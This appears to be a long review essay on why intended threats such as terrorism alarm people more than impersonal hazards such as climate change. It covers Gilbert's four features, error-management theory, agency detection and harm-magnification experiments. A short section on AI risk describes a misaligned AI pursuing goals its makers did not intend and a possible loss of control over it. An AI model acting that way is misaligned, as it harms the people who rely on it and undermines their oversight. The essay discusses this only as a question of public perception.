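# Why Hostile Agents Alarm People More Than Impersonal Hazards, and What This Means for AI Risk

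## The argument that climate change fails to alarm us

Researchers who study risk perception ask why people often fear one danger more than another that kills more people. One proposed answer is that people react more strongly to harm that somebody intends. On this view, a terrorist plot or a poisoning draws more attention, anger and money than a flood or an epidemic that kills as many people. In 2006, the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert used this idea, along with three others, to explain why Americans worried less about global warming than about terrorism.

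An intentional agent is a person, group, animal or machine that people see as acting on its own goals. An impersonal hazard is a source of harm that nobody intends, such as a flood or a disease. Climate change is also an impersonal hazard, even though people cause it, because nobody burns coal in order to heat the planet. Artificial intelligence is harder to classify because some of the dangers researchers describe come from a machine that acts on goals its makers never wanted.

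### Gilbert's four features

In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), a post on a Random House site, Gilbert recalls that the essay began with a telephone call from an editor at the *Los Angeles Times*. The editor asked why people were not "freaking out" if global warming was as devastating as Al Gore said. The editor added that people could not simply be indifferent to the future, because they quit smoking and save for retirement.

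In the essay itself, Gilbert (2006), in *If only gay sex caused global warming*, compared two ways of losing the World Trade Center site: men with box cutters, or melting ice sheets that flood lower Manhattan. He judged the flood, within a few decades, to be likelier than another shoe bomb on an airliner, and yet the government was spending billions of dollars on terrorism and essentially nothing on warming. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

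1. The human brain evolved to respond to threats that have four features: an intending agent, a moral offence, a present danger and a sudden change.
2. Terrorism has these features.
3. Global warming lacks them.
4. Public worry and government spending follow this evolved response more closely than they follow the odds. (Gilbert leaves this premise unstated, but the argument needs it.)

Conclusion: people worry less about global warming than about terrorism, even where warming is the likelier disaster.

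Gilbert explains the first feature, an agent with intentions, by noting that humans are social mammals. Their survival depended on working out what others knew, wanted and planned, so the brain became preoccupied with people and their intentions. His example is anthrax, which somebody mailed to American newsrooms and senators in 2001. People worried more about anthrax than influenza, although by his figures anthrax killed roughly nobody in an ordinary year and influenza killed between a quarter and half a million people. He also argues that few people would remember the date if lightning had brought two airliners down on a New York skyscraper.

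The moral feature concerns disgust and outrage, which Gilbert says push people to act. He writes that every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has one about atmospheric chemistry. This is the point of the essay's title and of its joke that millions would march if eating kittens warmed the planet.

His example of a present danger is a baseball flying at someone's face. The person ducks within milliseconds, using a mechanism that animals have had for hundreds of millions of years. The ability to act on a danger that has not yet arrived is much newer, a few million years old by his reckoning, and he compares it to software still in testing. His reply to the editor is that dental floss and pension plans show people can act for the future, but that this ability is new and unreliable.

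The last feature is sudden change. If the hum of a refrigerator rose in pitch over several weeks, nobody in the house would notice. Gilbert's other example is Los Angeles traffic, which grew over decades to a level that would have caused riots if it had arrived in one day. Unlike the household, the drivers knew that traffic was worse, but they grumbled and got used to it. Climate change looks more like the traffic, since most people learn of it from reports and do not have to detect it with their own senses.

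Gilbert kept the four features but changed their names. In a talk at the 2007 PopTech conference, he used the acronym PAIN, for threats that are personal, abrupt, immoral and happening now, according to notes by the blogger Ethan Zuckerman. "Personal" meant that the threat has a face, but a reader can easily take it to mean that the threat affects them. George Marshall, founder of the group Climate Outreach, used the same acronym in a 2014 book, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Why Our Brains Tune Out Climate Change*. In a radio interview, Alabama Public Radio's *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains* (2019), Gilbert and the host used four words beginning with I: intention, immoral, imminent and instantaneous.

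The interview also shows more clearly than the 2006 essay that a hazard's features can change. The host raised Greta Thunberg, the teenage activist who accused older people of wronging the young, and Gilbert agreed that the accusation worked because it made warming a moral offence. When the host mentioned farmers with ruined crops, Gilbert answered that these were the people up in arms, "exactly as the theory predicts". This is weak support, because he gave no figures and was fitting the theory to an example the host had just given him.

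The argument still leaves room for remedies. In a 2011 essay for *Nature*, which Bownds (2011) reproduces at length, Gilbert proposed two. One is to present problems as moral violations. He credits the slogan "Don't mess with Texas" with a 72% fall in littering, although the fall may have had other causes. The other is to teach people to reason about odds and consequences, since a five-minute lesson improved decisions a month later. Varella et al. (2025) also argue that evolved tendencies do not excuse inaction or prevent sustainable behaviour, and that understanding these tendencies should help in designing effective measures.

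### An essay without data

Gilbert had apparently never thought consciously about the editor's question before, but he writes in the Random House post that once he heard it "the answers came quickly". He also wrote that he might one day regard the resulting essay as the only important thing he had written. The essay is a scientist's newspaper piece and reports no experiment or survey of its own. Several of its most memorable claims are about hypothetical events, such as the lightning strike or a climate change inflicted by a dictator.

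On 5 July 2006, three days after Gilbert's essay was published, James Hughes of Trinity College sent it to a mailing list on existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A little over an hour later, Tyler Emerson forwarded it to SL4, a list where people discussed advanced AI. Neither added a comment, but Hughes's subject line, about brains "tuned to respond to specific risk signals", gave the essay's general claim without mentioning climate.

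The comparison of terrorism with global warming has a weakness as evidence for that general claim. The two differ on all four features at once, so comparing them cannot show which of the features matter. They also differ in other ways. The attacks of September 2001 had already happened when Gilbert wrote, and cutting emissions means changing how nearly everyone travels and heats a home. The comparison of anthrax with influenza has the same problem, since influenza is familiar and comes every winter. Any of these differences might explain part of why people worry more about terrorism and anthrax, without an evolved alarm.

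Psychologists try to separate such factors with vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different version of a short text, and compare the answers. One group might read that arson destroyed a house and the other that lightning did, with the damage identical in both. Because assignment is random, a difference in the answers must come from the wording or from chance, and a large enough sample makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, participants are only reacting to a paragraph, and their answers have no consequences for them.

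Researchers usually summarize such a difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. A *d* of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Researchers can also use *d* to compare a group's average with a known figure. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, respondents guessed on average that 43% of Americans worry about climate change, when the true share was 66%. Dividing that gap of about 23 percentage points by the guesses' standard deviation of roughly 25 gives the reported *d* of 0.92. The study also bears on Gilbert's opening claim that no one seems to care, because part of the apparent indifference comes from people underestimating how much others worry.

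### Four measures of alarm

Gilbert's alarm covers a great deal. Within one short essay it includes ducking a baseball, worrying about anthrax, feeling one's blood boil, voting, and spending federal money. Researchers measure these separately, and for the purpose of weighing evidence they fall into four groups:

- Bodily or attentional reaction: a change in sweating, heart rate or breathing, or in how quickly a person notices something.
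- Judged badness: how harmful, wrong or deserving of punishment people rate an event.
- Stated worry: what people tell a pollster when asked how much a problem concerns them.
- Support for costly action: what people would pay, give up or vote for.

The fear people report and their physical response to a threat often do not rise and fall together. In *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, Štolhoferová, Hladíková and colleagues (2026) showed each of 119 adults photographs of one type of danger, alternating with pictures of leaves. Sensors on two fingers recorded changes in the skin's electrical resistance, which falls as people sweat. Afterwards the participants rated their fear of the pictures from 1 to 7.

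| Pictures | Chance of a skin response | Average fear rating |
|---|---|---|
| Heights | 42% | 2.79 |
| Venomous snakes | 20% | 3.41 |
| Firearms | 19% | 3.16 |
| Airborne diseases | 16% | 2.57 |
| Leaves | 12% | not rated |

Snakes ranked first in reported fear, and heights ranked first by a wide margin in skin response. Each group had about 30 people, and among the four dangers, only the lead of heights in skin response was statistically reliable. The skin response result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Gilbert's first feature, because a cliff has no intentions, yet pictures of heights produced a stronger response than pictures of guns, most of them in somebody's hands. It fits his third feature better, since a photograph looking straight down suggests a fall that could happen now.

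Researchers have long known that the fear people report does not always match their bodily reactions. *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of research on this mismatch, called discordance. Some patients report intense fear while their heart rate stays normal, and others show the reverse. Beta-blockers can steady the heart and hands without necessarily relieving anxiety. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* (Daugherty, Jacksack and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in students who walked a virtual plank some 80 storeys up. Reported fear, heart rate and breathing all increased, but the students who reported the largest increase in fear were not reliably those whose bodies reacted most. The study had usable recordings from only about three dozen people, so it could have missed a modest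 link.

Researchers sometimes use worry, concern, perceived seriousness and perceived risk interchangeably, although they are distinct measures, as *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry* points out. The choice of measure affects the findings. According to *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, worry was the strongest single predictor of support for climate policy, while fear did not improve the prediction once the analysis included the other emotions. So a message that frightens people may not change their views on policy.

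The widest gap in the evidence on Gilbert's argument is between how much people worry about climate change and how much they will pay to combat it. In March 2026, Gallup found that 44% of American adults worried "a great deal" about global warming or climate change, close to the record of 46% in 2020. Even in 2011, a low point, the figure was 25%, so "no one seems to care" is wrong as a statement about worry. But a poll by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC (2025), and the AP-NORC research centre found that 38% would accept a carbon fee of $1 a month, down from 52% in 2021. A year later, EPIC (2026) reported that people would pay an average of about $29 a month to combat climate change, the lowest amount since the question was first asked. These polls used different questions and samples, so the comparison is rough, but worry has held roughly steady while willingness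 to pay has dropped.

People also rank problems against each other. *Social norms explain prioritization of climate policy* describes many Americans who regard climate change as a global threat but put other issues first. Political scientists call a problem's place in that ranking its issue salience. Governments have limited money and time, so salience may matter more to them than how worried people say they are when pollsters ask.

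For these reasons, a study of one measure cannot settle what the others would show. An experiment might show that readers judge arson worse than lightning without showing whether they would pay more to prevent it. A faster heart rate in a laboratory is even weaker evidence about how a government will spend its money. Gilbert's fourth, unstated premise is that the early reactions lead to the later ones, and it needs its own support.

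### An agent with its own goals

A misaligned agent is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not want. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly defines misalignment as the pursuit of unintended objectives, and notes that people might still control such a system with sufficient safety measures. Nobody at the company that built it means any harm, but the system acts towards a goal, and a person in its way could reasonably see it as an opponent.

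Two recent papers draw opposite lessons from this. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, think hostile AI captures people's attention in a way that climate change does not. Their example is Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry, and fear that worry about Skynet will leave too little for the climate. They offer this as a conjecture and do not measure anyone's worry.

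In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public over AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk did worst of all the themes, while jobs and children did best. They argue that this is because an AI takeover is abstract and has no precedent in anyone's life. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control over AI, but respondents to a five-country survey in June 2025 ranked AI below war, unemployment and climate change.

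If the danger from AI is an agent with its own goals, does it alarm people in a way that climate change does not, or is it still too abstract and distant?

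## Theories of why hostile agents cause more alarm

Gilbert's essay uses a few sentences about social mammals to explain why agents with intentions alarm people. Other researchers have developed fuller explanations. Some start from the fact that ignoring a real enemy is usually worse than running from an imaginary one. Others study how the mind detects agents and hostile groups, or how people decide that someone has done wrong. These explanations can all be true, but they differ on which dangers should alarm people most.

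### The cost of mistakes

An animal that hears a rustle in the bushes can make two mistakes. It can run when nothing is there, which is a false alarm, or stay when a predator is there, which is a miss. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2005), in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, worked out when it pays to run. Suppose that running costs 1 unit of energy and always prevents a loss of 1,000:

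| | Predator there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 1,000 | 0 |

Running costs 1 in either case. Staying costs, on average, 1,000 times the probability *p* that a predator is there. So running is the cheaper choice whenever 1,000 × *p* is more than 1, which means whenever *p* is above 0.1%. The general rule is to respond when

*p* > cost of responding ÷ loss avoided

The rule uses the loss avoided rather than the whole loss because defences sometimes fail. If running saved the animal only half the time, it would avoid a loss of 500 on average, and the threshold would double to 0.2%.

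An animal that follows this rule will often flee when there is no danger. For a rustle exactly at the threshold, 999 flights out of 1,000 are false alarms. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because manufacturers deliberately set smoke detectors to go off too often. Across all the noises the animal flees, the share of false alarms is lower, because some noises are more clearly signs of danger. In one of Nesse's examples, a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, a tenth of all noises come from a real danger, and those noises tend to be louder. An animal following the best possible rule then flees from 99.96% of the dangers, and 89% of its flights are false alarms.

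A person can follow the rule without believing anything untrue. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) describes a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Taking the bet is sensible even for someone who knows they will probably lose a dollar. Error management theory, which applies the rule to human psychology, usually makes the stronger claim that people evolved to overestimate how likely certain dangers are, because some mistakes harmed our ancestors more than others. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives reasons why evolution might have produced distorted beliefs instead of accurate calculation. Calculation is slow and needs information that animals rarely have, and a simple bias may have been easier to evolve.

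The rule does not depend on whether the threat is an agent. If drowning is 1,000 times as bad as climbing a hill, a family that hears a river rising should climb when the chance of a flood is above 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to a family that hears footsteps outside. Nesse's list of defences includes shelter against extreme weather and disgust against infection, as well as flight from predators and suspicion of other people. Nesse (2018) later applied the rule to coughs, vomiting and panic attacks in *The smoke detector principle*.

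Johnson and colleagues found the same reasoning in fields from theology to international relations, and two of their examples bear on Gilbert's comparison. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that a state is better off overestimating a rival's hostility than underestimating it. The ecologist Stephen Pacala and colleagues argued that society is too slow to raise environmental alarms, because inaction costs so much more than action. Since this reasoning supports alarm about both enemies and the environment, it cannot explain on its own why enemies alarm people more.

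The theory therefore needs a further claim about which cues the mind detects. Natural selection could only tune the brain to cues that accompanied danger for many generations. Nesse gives a medical example of how a response can do harm when its cue has a different cause. The kidneys retain water when the heart pumps too little blood. This helps if the cause is dehydration, as it nearly always was in the past, but in heart failure the extra fluid makes the condition worse.

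Korteling, Paradies and Sassen-van Meer (2023), in *Cognitive bias and how to improve sustainable decision making*, make a similar argument about the environment. Our ancestors could see or feel most of the effects of their actions, so they had little need to be alarmed by dangers they couldn't perceive. This explanation is plausible for climate change, but it doesn't cover every impersonal hazard. Flash floods, for example, are loud and visible, and they happened long before humans existed. If people react more strongly to an attacker than to a flash flood, the explanation has to include something particular to agents.

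### Detecting agents

According to the review *Religion and Morality*, the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that mistaking a predator for a tree in the wind was more dangerous for our ancestors than mistaking a tree for a predator. Natural selection should therefore have left people too ready to see agents, including faces in clouds. The psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hyperactive agency detection device. Some researchers also use the term for a tendency to infer an unseen agent when an event has no obvious cause. This tendency might lead villagers who fall ill one after another to suspect a poisoner before they suspect contaminated well water.

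Both writers were mainly trying to explain belief in gods and spirits. Others have since applied the idea elsewhere, and *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* uses it to explain why ethicists worry about AI.

Supporters of Guthrie's explanation often cite an animation of simple moving shapes that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s. *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* recounts that viewers were strongly inclined to see the shapes as having intentions. This is good evidence that people attribute intentions easily, but weaker evidence for Guthrie's explanation, because the viewers were in no danger and had no harmful mistake to avoid.

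More direct tests have mostly counted against the idea that people have a dedicated, over-sensitive agent detector. If the detector exists to protect people from enemies, they should see more imaginary agents when they expect dangerous ones. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) tested this prediction in a preregistered virtual reality study, *Revisiting feeling of threat and agency detection*, and could not confirm it.

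*I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026) tested whether ambiguity alone makes people see agents that aren't there. The researchers showed 74 people short animations of white dots on a black screen. In half of the animations, twelve of the dots marked the body of a walking person, and in the other half those twelve were scrambled. The researchers added between 24 and 192 other moving dots to hide the walker. If people have an over-sensitive detector for agents, they should report more false sightings as the picture gets harder to read. Instead, the more dots the researchers added, the more participants leaned towards answering that nobody was there.

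This is a problem for the idea that the mind sees agents whenever the evidence is unclear. However, missing a walker in this experiment had no consequences for the participants, so the error-cost rule gave them no reason to favor reporting one. The result could still be consistent with a detector that responds only to possible danger. The virtual reality study is a bigger problem for the theory because it included a threat, although a threat that people know is virtual may be too mild to trigger the detector.

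*Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* examines visitors to a paranormal fair, where people with an over-sensitive detector should be easy to find. When believers sorted ambiguous pictures into faces and houses, they did no better than chance and showed no bias towards faces. Sceptics did show a bias, and more often called an ambiguous face a house.

Efferson and colleagues compared the effects of real costs and a suggested agent. In Zurich, 670 people took part in sessions that involved guessing whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a one-in-three chance, and each person who guessed got a private clue that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, a mistake cost twice as much when the state was red as when it was blue. In some, the instructions for red also described losses as punishments ("We will punish you") instead of saying that income would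 fall. The researchers hoped this wording would bring an agent to mind and push people towards guessing red.

The higher cost had a large effect on guesses, but the researchers detected no effect from the wording. People took more care to avoid expensive mistakes, as the error-cost rule recommends, but they did so in response to the money at stake. However, the wording only weakly suggested an agent, because participants knew that the experimenters were paying them, and reading a line in the instructions is very different from encountering a stranger in the dark.

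Expecting walkers did make people report them more often in the dot experiment. The researchers told one group that 75% of the animations contained a walker and another group that 25% did, when the true figure was 50%. The first group answered "yes" more often, and the gap was largest where the picture was hardest to read (*d* = 1.55). When participants could see nothing, they may simply have relied on the percentage they had been given. But the result also fits Marc Andersen's alternative theory that people see imaginary agents when they expect agents and the evidence is poor. On this view, travellers who have heard about bandits are more likely than others to mistake bushes in the mist for people. People's fears would then depend more on the stories they have heard than on an inherited detector.

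A more basic limit of agency detection theory is that it tries to explain why people see agents who are not there. Gilbert asks why a known agent alarms people more than a known flood, and nobody in 2001 doubted that the hijackers were agents. Even if all of Guthrie's claims were true, they would answer Gilbert's question only indirectly, by suggesting that hostile agents were an important danger for our ancestors.

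### Terrorism as an attack by a hostile group

Moncrieff (2024), in *Terrorism as Coalitional Predation*, deals with known agents, and is more specific about which ones should cause alarm. The theory is that the human mind has a template for recognising one ancient danger, a group that attacks without warning and wants to destroy its rivals. It is supposed to work roughly as follows:

1. People pick up cues about what the attackers can do, such as how many there are and how well they coordinate.
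2. They pick up cues about what the attackers want. Surprise attacks and indiscriminate killing suggest that the attackers are not looking for a deal.
3. They combine these with a sense of how much support they can expect from their own side, and arrive at a feeling of how safe their group is.
4. If that feeling drops sharply, they become anxious and watchful, close ranks, and favour retaliation.

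The theory relies on a distinction between anger and hatred. An angry group is bargaining, so it makes threats, escalates by steps, and stops when it gets what it wants. A group that hates its rivals wants them gone, so it gives no warning, and signs of weakness encourage it. Offering concessions to such a group is dangerous, though it is a reasonable response to an angry one, so Moncrieff expects people to react to apparent hatred with retaliation or flight.

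Whether an attacker belongs to a group matters because the danger can outlast him. If villagers kill a man who attacked them alone, the danger is over, but if he has friends who think as he does, most of it remains. This could explain why people talk differently about a lone gunman and a terrorist, even when the two kill the same number. In one study that Moncrieff cites, Americans pictured mass shooters and "lone wolves" as sad and lonely, and terrorists as outsiders with an ideology. The same reasoning could explain why people feel relief when a shooting in a public place turns out to be a gang dispute, since the attackers were never interested in the bystanders.

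The theory could also explain why fear lasts. People beside a river can see the danger passing when the water falls, but a quiet month is much less reassuring when the danger is a hidden enemy, who would also be quiet while preparing. People have little evidence of such a group's strength, and Moncrieff thinks they tend to overestimate it. Al-Qaeda had about 170 core members in 2002, far fewer than its reputation suggested.

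Moncrieff supports the theory by fitting it to earlier studies, and reports no new experiment. Those studies found that people are more likely to call an attack terrorism when the attackers are outsiders, belong to an organisation, or kill indiscriminately. They also found that people who see terrorists as irrational tend to prefer military action to diplomacy. Moncrieff argues that the theory does better than "probability neglect", the idea that people fix on a terrible outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. Probability neglect doesn't explain why the attacker's group membership seems to matter even when the outcome is the same.

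The argument is reasonable, but learning and prejudice could explain much of the same evidence. People learn from the news what the word "terrorism" means, and prejudice against foreigners could make outsiders seem more threatening without any inherited template. The studies also compare attacks only with other attacks. They can show that people fear organised outsiders more than lone locals, but testing whether people fear attacks more than floods or disease would require different experiments.

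If Moncrieff is right, Gilbert's first feature is too broad. People would feel the strongest alarm only if they thought an attacker intended harm, was capable, had others behind him, and could not be bought off. Gilbert's anthrax example is consistent with this. The letters arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks and nobody knew who had sent them, so Americans had some reason to suspect an organised enemy.

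### Moral judgement

Gilbert's second feature was moral offence, and the psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff developed it in *Climate change and moral judgement* (2012). They give six reasons why climate change does not strike people as a moral offence:

1. Climate change is abstract and complicated, so understanding it takes effort, whereas moral reactions are usually quick.
2. Nobody intends it, and people judge unintended harm less harshly.
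3. People in rich countries contribute to it themselves. They dislike feeling guilty, so they look for reasons to play the problem down.
4. Forecasts are uncertain, which leaves room for wishful thinking.
5. The issue has become political, and people follow the moral views of their own side.
6. Most of the victims live far away or in the future, and people feel less obligation to them.

Only the second reason depends directly on the lack of a hostile agent. It draws on a large body of research in which people judge an act by its intent as well as its outcome. The psychologists Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz go further in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012), arguing that a typical moral judgement needs both an agent who intends harm and a victim who suffers it. Murder fits this pattern much better than global warming does, because billions of people contribute to warming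 without meaning harm, and it is rarely possible to name a person it killed.

However, blame does not require intent, although an intending wrongdoer makes it easier. People blame drunk drivers, careless surgeons and companies that hide a defect, even though none of them wanted anybody to get hurt. In each case, somebody should have known better. An oil company that understood the effects of its product and misled the public about them would also fit this description, and some campaigners present climate change this way.

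Gray and colleagues also suggest that people who see a victim will look for a culprit. Efferson and colleagues open their paper with an example from early modern Europe, where Christians killed thousands of innocent people whom they took for agents of Satan. If this tendency is strong, people may come to blame an agent for an impersonal hazard. They can see an epidemic as bad luck at first and as a crime once they have settled on a culprit, rightly or wrongly.

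Under the third reason, climate change does have wrongdoers, and they include the people whose alarm is in question. Outrage at an enemy is easy and may even be pleasant, unlike outrage at one's own car and heating. Gilbert's comparison with terrorism doesn't separate the lack of an enemy from the presence of guilt. An asteroid would lack an enemy, but nobody would have contributed to the hazard, so people would have no guilt to avoid. On this account, they should find it easier to take seriously than climate change.

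Markowitz and Shariff's paper is a review, and most of the experiments it cites concerned other moral questions. Its six reasons are sensible hypotheses, but the review does not estimate how much each one matters. If distance and politics explain most of the public's weak reaction to climate change, then having a villain to blame would not change public feeling very much.

### Is stronger alarm at agents a bias?

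There are two main arguments that it is reasonable to fear a terrorist plot more than a flood that would kill as many people. One is about how adversaries behave, and the other is about the effects of many deaths at once.

An adversary can adapt. Unlike a flooding river, an attacker may look for the weakest point in a town's defenses, and may switch to another town because the first has built a wall. An attacker who succeeds may also try again, and others may copy the method. This makes one year's death toll from attacks a poor guide to the next year's. The number of people who die of heart disease changes slowly, but a terrorist group that killed ten people this year might kill nobody next year, or thousands.

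Adversaries, unlike rivers, can also be deterred. Some potential attackers will give up the idea if they expect retaliation, so a reputation for anger is useful. A community that reacted to murders as calmly as to deaths from lightning would probably have more murders. Moncrieff notes that people are more willing to punish when they expect to deal with the offender again, which is when deterrence is worth the effort.

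These are good reasons to worry about more than an attack's immediate damage, but they also apply to some impersonal hazards. The extra concern is justified because the danger can grow or change in response to what people do, and this does not require intention. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and epidemics spread from one victim to the next. An attacker can also avoid a guarded building and choose an unguarded one, whereas a levee keeps working because floods do not adapt to it. So the fact that enemies adapt is a reason to watch them closely, but it can also be a reason to spend less on fixed defences against them.

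The other argument comes from Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*. They ask whether a disaster that kills many people at once does more damage than a steady risk that kills the same number over time. Their simplest example is a population of 40, with ten children, ten young adults, ten older adults and ten elderly people. At each step everyone moves up one age group, the elderly die, and each young adult has one child. A disaster kills five young adults in the first step, or a disease kills one young adult in each of the first five steps. Following these rules gives the population at each step:

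| Step | Disaster | Disease | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 39 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 37 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The differences add up to 20, which the paper describes as 20 more people-years lost to the disaster than to the disease. The disaster does more damage because its victims die sooner and so do not have the children they would have had in the meantime.

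The researchers then ran more realistic simulations. In a population of 160, about the size of an ancestral community, they compared a disaster that killed half of one age group at once with one that killed the same number over ten years. The sudden disaster usually reduced the population more over time, especially when it killed children or young adults. When it killed older people, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. Simulations with the American population of 2010, and with a different model of population growth, also gave more reason to fear the sudden disaster. The researchers conclude that people are right to fear sudden disasters more, although they do not claim that the pattern holds in every case.

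The arithmetic is correct, but it does little to justify a special fear of enemies. The paper's examples of sudden disasters include earthquakes and pandemics as well as terrorist attacks, so its argument is about many people dying at once and doesn't depend on intent. It supports Gilbert's point about sudden change more than his point about agents. The simulated disasters are also much larger than real attacks. They killed 20% or more of an age group, or 30% of everybody, while the attacks of September 2001 killed about 0.001% of Americans. At that scale the effect on later births is tiny. In the simple example, both populations end up at 30, so the disaster makes the loss come earlier but doesn't make the final loss larger.

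Fear does not follow the size of disasters very well either, which makes it a poor guide to dangers that could kill millions. In a study by Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero, cited by Bodemer and colleagues, people's fear peaked for risks that would kill about 100 people and did not increase for larger numbers. This makes some sense if our ancestors lived in groups of about that size, since losing 100 people would have meant losing the whole group.

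None of these arguments justifies neglecting a larger impersonal harm. Suppose terrorists are expected to kill 300 people a year and a disease 30,000. Deaths from terrorism might deserve extra weight because terrorists adapt, inspire others, and kill young people all at once. But even if each of those deaths counted ten times over, which would be generous, the disease would still be ten times as bad. Comparisons between dangers should cover the total harm, including what the special features of adversaries add to it, and the amount of harm that each dollar would prevent. A smaller danger can deserve more money if it is much cheaper to reduce.

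The error-cost rule does not justify the neglect, because it justifies false alarms only when they do little harm. Schneier quotes Nesse on this condition in *Fear and Overreaction*. A bird that flies away from a shadow loses a few seconds of feeding, but national security is far more expensive. Moncrieff cites an estimate that the increase in American spending on homeland security since 2001 would be worth its cost only if it prevented four large attacks a day. Screening a whole population for terrorists also produces many false alarms, because there are so few terrorists to find. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, Schneier estimated that each real plot uncovered might come with tens of millions of them.

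Nesse gives a more ordinary example of too much caution: many towns ban parking next to fire hydrants, although the chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000. He suspects that the lost parking is worth far more than the occasional benefit, and that towns would be safer if they installed meters and gave the money to the fire department.

False alarms about enemies can also do more harm than false alarms about the weather, because the enemy may notice. Preparing for a flood that never comes wastes some sandbags, but arming against a peaceful neighbour may frighten it into arming too. Johnson and colleagues warn that when two parties both have an error to manage, each can respond to the other's bias by exaggerating its own. Tetlock's advice to overestimate a rival's hostility is therefore riskier than it seems, since a rival who sees the preparations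 may become as hostile as the state feared.

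## Experiments on intended, accidental and natural harm

Some vignette experiments describe the same damage in every version of a story and change only its cause. Most of them measure how bad people judge the harm to be, so they are weaker evidence about worry or spending.

### Deliberate and mistaken harm

The best-known experiments of this kind appear in the 2013 paper *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske of Princeton University. In one of them, 80 people read about the head of a profit-sharing company whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make the employees work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but people who read about the deliberate loss rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100,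 according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

Ames and Fiske use the term "harm magnification" for judging the same damage to be larger when somebody caused it on purpose. However, the readers may not have been mistaken. A boss who deliberately costs employees money might do it again, and it is reasonable to count that risk as extra harm.

A better test is to have people estimate damage when the correct amount is known. Ames and Fiske gave 55 people a story about a town with a severe water shortage, then showed them a quick series of losses, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and asked them to estimate the total, which was $2,862.

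| Cause of the shortage | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A man deliberately diverted the river | $5,120 | 79% too high |
| Nobody intended it | $2,753 | 4% too low |

Participants still exaggerated the losses when the researchers paid them to be accurate. They also did so when they had a separate space for punitive damages (extra money a court makes a wrongdoer pay as punishment), where they could have expressed their anger without inflating the losses.

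In this experiment, people estimated the unintended damage almost perfectly and misjudged only the deliberate damage. Gilbert complained that people care too little about impersonal hazards, but if this result holds outside the laboratory, the problem is more that they overreact to enemies.

Accounts differ on what the comparison group read. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion of the river, whereas the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a natural drought. If it was a drought, the two stories differed both in whether a person was involved and in whether he meant harm, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The company story avoids this problem because the same man loses the money in both versions.

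Ames and Fiske think that people who want to blame somebody exaggerate the damage as part of building a case against him. In their analysis, the wish to blame fully mediated the effect, meaning that once they accounted for how much participants wanted to blame the culprit, they could detect no further effect of intent on the damage estimates. This fits their explanation without proving it, because they randomly assigned the stories but not the wish to blame. Someone who overestimated the damage for another reason might want to blame the man more as a result.

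Two years later, Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, measured the desire to blame more directly. Researchers had usually inferred it from how blameworthy people said a person was, but people can consider someone blameworthy without wanting to blame them. Ames and Fiske therefore borrowed methods from research on animals, which cannot report what they want, so scientists watch what they choose and how hard they work for it. In one experiment, participants could blame, condemn and punish the culprit or do other appealing tasks instead. They were more likely to choose blaming when the harm was intended. In another experiment, participants also put more effort into blaming, did it faster and kept going longer when the harm was intended. Intended harm therefore seems to make people want to blame someone, as well as believe that someone deserves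 blame.

Intent can also change how people see the victim. Scientific American describes a study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania about Ann, a hospital patient in a persistent vegetative state, and a nurse who cut off her food supply. Participants who read that the nurse did this intentionally thought Ann had more of a mind than those who read that it was unintentional. This is another way intent can raise people's estimates of harm, since a victim who seems more aware also seems able to suffer more.

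### Other tests of harm magnification

No other team appears to have published an exact replication of the river experiment, but several have found harm magnification with other stories. The closest test involved people whose job is to weigh intent.

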